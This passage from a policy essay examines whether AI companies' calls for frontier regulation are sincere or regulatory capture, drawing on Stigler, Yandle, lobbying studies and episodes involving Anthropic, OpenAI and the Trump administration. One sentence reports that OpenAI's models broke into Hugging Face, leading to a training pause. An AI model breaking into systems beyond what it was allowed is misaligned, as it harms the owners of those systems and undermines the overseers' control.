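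In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a possible federal law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace the whole field. Amodei still considered a complete pause neither possible nor desirable, and he wanted to keep chip export controls. By then, Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators and was voluntarily taking other steps toward the framework.

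Congress had not passed a frontier safety law by early December 2026. The pending bills will lapse in January, and the new Democratic majorities will still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

### Which builders the government was ahead of

Sorting the episodes requires some judgment about the companies that stayed silent. The table uses their public statements and reported lobbying.

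| Episode | Builders on the government's side | Builders who advised otherwise | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| House vote to ban state AI laws, 2025 | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, and broadly OpenAI | Anthropic | Ahead of some |
| Postponed testing order, May 2026 | Meta's and xAI's chief executives | Anthropic, OpenAI | Ahead of some |
| Latta's letter on Mythos, May 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI, on the evidence of their sources | None known | Ahead of the regulator |
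| Refusal to support a slowdown, September 2026 | None clearly | Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI's chief executive, leaders at Google | Closest to ahead of every builder |

The export order, the Great American AI Act draft and the state legislators' statement don't belong in the table, because in those cases officials wanted more restriction than the companies faced or imposed on themselves.

The September refusal is the only episode that comes close to fitting the first class. Musk, who had helped stop a voluntary review in May, now favored caution. The episode falls short mainly because Zuckerberg had opposed even voluntary testing and had not publicly joined the call to slow down. Nvidia sells chips to all the developers and would probably lose sales if they trained models more slowly.

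By refusing, Trump left in place the competition that the builders said was pushing them to go faster than they thought wise. He didn't order anyone to build faster, and each company remained free to wait.

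## Whether the builders' caution is sincere

When Sacks told Altman and Amodei to go ahead and slow down by themselves, he was also questioning their motives. A company may ask for rules because they would burden its rivals, because the public likes companies that seem responsible, or because a regulator's approval would protect it in court. If those are the real reasons, a lawmaker may be right to ignore the request.

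### How a rule can help the company it binds

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. An industry with political power asks the government to keep new firms out rather than give it cash, because cash would attract new firms to share it. Stigler's main example was the quota on imported oil, which cost Americans at least $5 billion a year in higher prices. He estimated that the quota was worth as much to the industry as $2.5 billion in cash, but refiners would have had to share the cash with newcomers.

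In the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railroads, every state limited how heavy a truck could be. Stigler also compared these limits and found they were tighter where the average rail haul was short, which is where trucks competed with trains most. But the limits were looser where the roads were better, as they would be if legislators were only protecting the pavement. The same law could therefore serve both the railroads and the public.

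Writers now use "regulatory capture" to describe rules that come to serve the firms they govern, or some of those firms against others. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase in his article. An essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article.

In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Salop and Scheffman described how a company can compete by raising its rivals' costs instead of cutting its own prices to drive them out. According to Hviid and Olczak's *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, Salop and Scheffman considered this threat more credible than a price war because it pays off quickly and works even if the rivals survive.

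Suppose a testing rule costs every AI developer $20 million a year. That is 20 cents per subscriber for a company with 100 million subscribers, and $10 per subscriber for a company with 2 million. If the small company has to raise its prices, and the large one can then charge $1 more a year without losing customers, the large one collects an extra $100 million, five times what the rule cost it. If the law exempts small companies, the rule favors the small one instead, because only the large one pays the $20 million.

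A license can also protect its holder from liability. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that the FDA's strictest form of approval blocks many state lawsuits against medical device makers. In the earlier model, such a license would lower *L*, the builder's loss from an accident, and might make the builder less careful.

The economist Bruce Yandle explained why such rules find public support. He joined a White House price-monitoring council in 1976 expecting to teach regulators some economics, and found that companies were sometimes afraid he would succeed in removing a costly rule. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he compared these companies to bootleggers, who support laws closing bars on Sundays because they get a day without competition. Baptists support the same laws on moral grounds, which serve as the public justification.

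In Yandle's story these are different people, but an AI developer can be both. It may believe its technology is dangerous and also expect to profit from the rule it proposes. Lawmakers are especially exposed to such self-interested advice, according to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), because in a fast-moving field they depend on the dominant companies for expertise. However, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, concedes that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep competitors out.

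### Altman on licenses

In May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI systems above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke those licenses. He added that the rules should not hold back smaller companies or open-source researchers.

Altman's company took a different position in Europe. In a story that Abiri cites, Reuters reported later that month that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it couldn't comply with the AI Act. In June, TIME reported on documents showing that OpenAI had urged European officials in 2022 not to treat its general-purpose models as "high risk." Altman could consistently want licenses for powerful future systems and think GPT-3 was harmless. But the American license would probably have been a small burden on OpenAI at the time, while the European rules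 threatened products it was already selling.

By May 2025 Altman had changed his advice. At the Senate hearing on the AI race, Cruz asked how a European-style system of prior approval would affect America's chances, and Altman said it would be "disastrous." He also suggested that the industry could work out its own standards, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Cruz was more wary of standards than Altman, calling them a "code word for regulation."

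In June 2026, days after Trump signed the order on voluntary testing, Altman went back to Washington. The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* reports that he asked for more money for the Commerce Department's testing program, and for scientists who understand cybersecurity and biological weapons. He also urged Congress to reject any requirement for federal approval before a release. This conflicts with what he said in 2023, although the article calls it consistent with OpenAI's earlier positions.

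Capture theory can explain Altman's reversal on licensing. In 2023 OpenAI was well ahead, and a license would mostly have delayed the companies trying to catch up. Two years later several rivals were close behind or level, so waiting for a license would have delayed OpenAI too. But the new administration also disliked AI rules, and Altman may have dropped a request that had no chance, or he may have decided after watching Europe that licensing worked badly. His public statements fit all of these explanations. Whichever is true, a senator who had written a licensing law on Altman's advice in 2023 would have found him opposed to it by 2025.

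### The accusation against Anthropic

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, published an essay on AI and fear. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) summarizes his argument as a claim that too many people pretend AI cannot threaten humanity. Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups. Clark called the attack "perplexing."

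A week later, Amodei (2025) defended the company in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. Anthropic had supported SB 53, the California law that makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols. The law exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and Amodei said Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers.

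The point about customers is weaker than it sounds, because the start-ups that buy Claude are not the ones that might build a competing model. The exemption is a better answer, since it covers both kinds of start-up and removes the advantage that the testing rule gave the large company in the example. Stigler thought politics often favors small firms whatever the large ones want. The oil quotas, for example, gave the smallest refiners 11.4% of their daily needs and the largest only 3.8%. So an exemption in a law shows what a big company wanted only if the company proposed it. Amodei told KQED that Anthropic didn't want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of" it, which suggests that it also cared about its reputation.

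Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give Sacks a stronger case. In July 2026, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 came close to matching the best American models, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of others signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) calls Anthropic the most prominent holdout. Amodei said he had "never advocated" a ban. Still, a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, so a rule requiring developers to monitor or withdraw their models would burden Anthropic little and make open releases nearly impossible. Anthropic could support such a rule for safety reasons, commercial reasons or both.

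The timing of Anthropic's requests can also be read in two ways. In 2024, the sponsor of an earlier California bill, SB 1047, dropped a proposed government oversight committee, relying partly on Anthropic's input, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). In June 2026, Anthropic asked for a government power to block releases. Its annual rate of revenue rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $65 billion in August 2026. A company that wanted to shut out competitors would ask for such a power once it was ahead. But Anthropic's models had also become far better at breaking into computers, which would give an honest company a reason to ask for the same thing.

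Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, saying that Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI," a reference to the state offices that license American drivers. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI,’*, took Amodei's side, noting that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. This shows that regulation can coexist with competition where entry is cheap. Training a frontier model costs so much that few companies could enter even without rules, and rules might discourage those few more easily.

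Fortune (2025) reported that the investor Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic, but his firm had invested in the company. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) judged from years of covering companies that Clark and Amodei were sincere, but this is a reporter's impression of their characters.

Even if Sacks were right about the motive, Anthropic could be right about the danger, just as the bootleggers' profits in Yandle's example don't show whether Sunday drinking hurt anyone. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarizes the economist Sam Peltzman's milder version of Stigler's theory. Rules that make drugs or banks safer can also favor large companies, which can afford the paperwork more easily. A legislator who suspects a proposal would do both can keep the safety requirement and remove the advantage, much as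 California did with its revenue threshold.

### Comparing what companies say in different places

Broockman dealt with misleading statements by comparing what the same actor told different audiences. Researchers have begun to do this for AI on a larger scale, but the results are hard to interpret.

*Reproducibility is not construct validity* (Batzdorfer and Santagiustina, 2026) compares the concerns that 348 participants in the European Commission's consultation on its planned AI law expressed in survey answers and in free text. The consultation ran in rounds from 2020 to 2021. A language model scored the texts from 0 to 5 on concern about safety, rights and whether people can understand an AI system's decisions. The researchers put both sets of scores on a common scale and subtracted the survey score from the text score, so a positive number means more concern in the text than in the survey.

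| Group | Participants | Average gap | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business associations | 38 | +1.00 | 0.68 to 1.33 |
| NGOs | 65 | −0.15 | −0.39 to 0.09 |
| Academics | 48 | −0.20 | −0.52 to 0.11 |
| Public authorities | 15 | −0.70 | −1.32 to −0.07 |

In Batzdorfer and Santagiustina's study, business associations sounded much more worried in their written submissions than in their survey answers, as one would expect if they were trying to look responsible. But the model's safety scores for the texts had almost no correlation with the survey scores (0.03). The model measured whether a text discussed safety risks, while the survey measured how concerned the participant was. A trade group that spends five pages arguing that safety rules are unnecessary might score high on the first and low on the second. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina don't treat the gap as proof of strategy.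 The texts and survey answers also both went to the Commission, so the study can't show what companies say in private.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 2,664 public comments to American regulators on 40 potential AI rules and extracted the sources each one cited. They concluded that their findings complicate the view that public comments, on their own, let industry capture regulators by supplying their information. The study is more relevant to who informs regulators than to whether companies mean what they write.

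A third study suggests that companies use their influence against rules more often than for them. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) sorted the tactics in 100 news articles into 27 types and counted 249 instances. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it is red tape (15). Sacks accuses Anthropic of the opposite, using its influence to get rules passed. One of the 27 types fits his charge: "ethics washing," or posing as a guardian of safety without doing much about it.

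Categorizing the articles required a lot of judgment. Two people read each of the 100 articles separately. They chose exactly the same tactics for only 21 and had none in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion. Birhane and colleagues say they don't try to measure how much capture occurs.

American lobbying records don't show which side a company took, which makes them hard to compare with its speeches. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counted more than 3,500 federal lobbyists, a quarter of the total, who reported working on AI, data centers or self-driving vehicles. Bloomberg Government found that OpenAI and Anthropic had some of the biggest increases in AI lobbying in 2025, when they disagreed about state laws.

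### Acts that cost something

A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its sincerity than its statements, because an insincere company won't pay much to look careful. Suppose looking careful is worth $10 million to any company, and a company that fears an accident also expects to save $30 million by avoiding one. If companies act only when the gain exceeds the cost, only the company that fears an accident will take a precaution that costs $20 million.

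| Act | Cost | Company that only wants to look careful (gains 10) | Company that fears an accident (gains 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving a speech | 1 | Does it | Does it |
| Holding back a product for some months | 25 | Refuses | Does it |
| Leaving the business | 60 | Refuses | Refuses |

Only the middle row distinguishes the two companies. If rivals would take the market, a frightened company would also refuse Sacks's challenge to slow down alone. The challenge may then belong in the bottom row, and lawmakers could learn nothing about sincerity from it.

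Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms belongs in the middle row, since it risked billions of dollars in revenue. So does its decision to withhold Mythos Preview from the public, although the secrecy also brought publicity. Its support for SB 53 is much weaker evidence, because the company already published a safety policy and the bill's requirement to do so added little burden. Amodei also says Anthropic gave up revenue by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control, but that is evidence of its views on China rather than on accidents.

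OpenAI has also passed a version of the test. In August 2026 it disclosed that it had paused parts of its training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face, and that some of its largest training runs were still on hold, Kahn reported. OpenAI relies on training to keep up with its rivals, so the pause put it at a disadvantage. But the pause came just after an embarrassing incident, when the company had more reason than usual to look careful.

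A company that gives up money because of a danger shows that it believes the danger is real, but it could be mistaken, or it may fear only its own losses. Lawmakers would have less need to guess at companies' motives if government scientists could test the models themselves. That is a good reason to fund the testing Altman asked for, even if he asked for it to avoid something stricter.

### Whether lawmakers are repeating what they heard

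Lawmakers' sincerity is open to similar doubt, because an official who seems to be hurrying the builders may be repeating what investors and other builders told him. Sacks was a venture capitalist when he attacked Anthropic from the White House, as The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* noted, so it is hard to tell whether he was speaking for the government or for start-up investors. Abiri thinks the argument for deregulation survives because it suits companies that want freedom and politicians who want a simple story.

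If this is the usual explanation, lawmakers rarely push faster than every builder advises. That wouldn't make the lawmakers wrong, since an investor's argument, like a builder's, can be both self-serving and correct.

One way to test whether an official is just repeating a company's views is to see what the official does when the company changes its mind. OpenAI came to accept state safety laws in 2026, but the Trump administration kept trying to override them. Trump also rejected a slowdown after Altman and Musk had spoken in favor of one. He was therefore not simply repeating their views, though he may have been listening to investors, or to Meta and Nvidia.

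Meeting records would show whether an official changed position after meeting a particular visitor. Birhane and colleagues note that researchers have used freedom-of-information requests to study the lobbying of European officials. In the United States, Congress is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, and federal lobbying reports don't have to name the members a lobbyist met.

Draft texts are stronger evidence when a company's wording predates the bill and is too unusual to be a coincidence. The drone association made this kind of claim when it boasted that its suggestions had been copied word for word. Shared phrases about beating China do not prove copying, because both sides had used them for years.

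Donations are public but easy to misread, because donors often choose politicians who already agree with them. TechCentral.ie counts Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, among Trump's biggest donors. A gift suggests influence only if the politician's position changed afterward or differed from what the politician's party and voters wanted.

The most useful records of the 2026 decisions are probably in the White House, including those showing who called Trump before he postponed the testing order and what they said. Under the Presidential Records Act, the public can begin requesting them five years after he leaves office, which would be January 2034 if he serves out his term. He can keep some confidential for up to 12 years.
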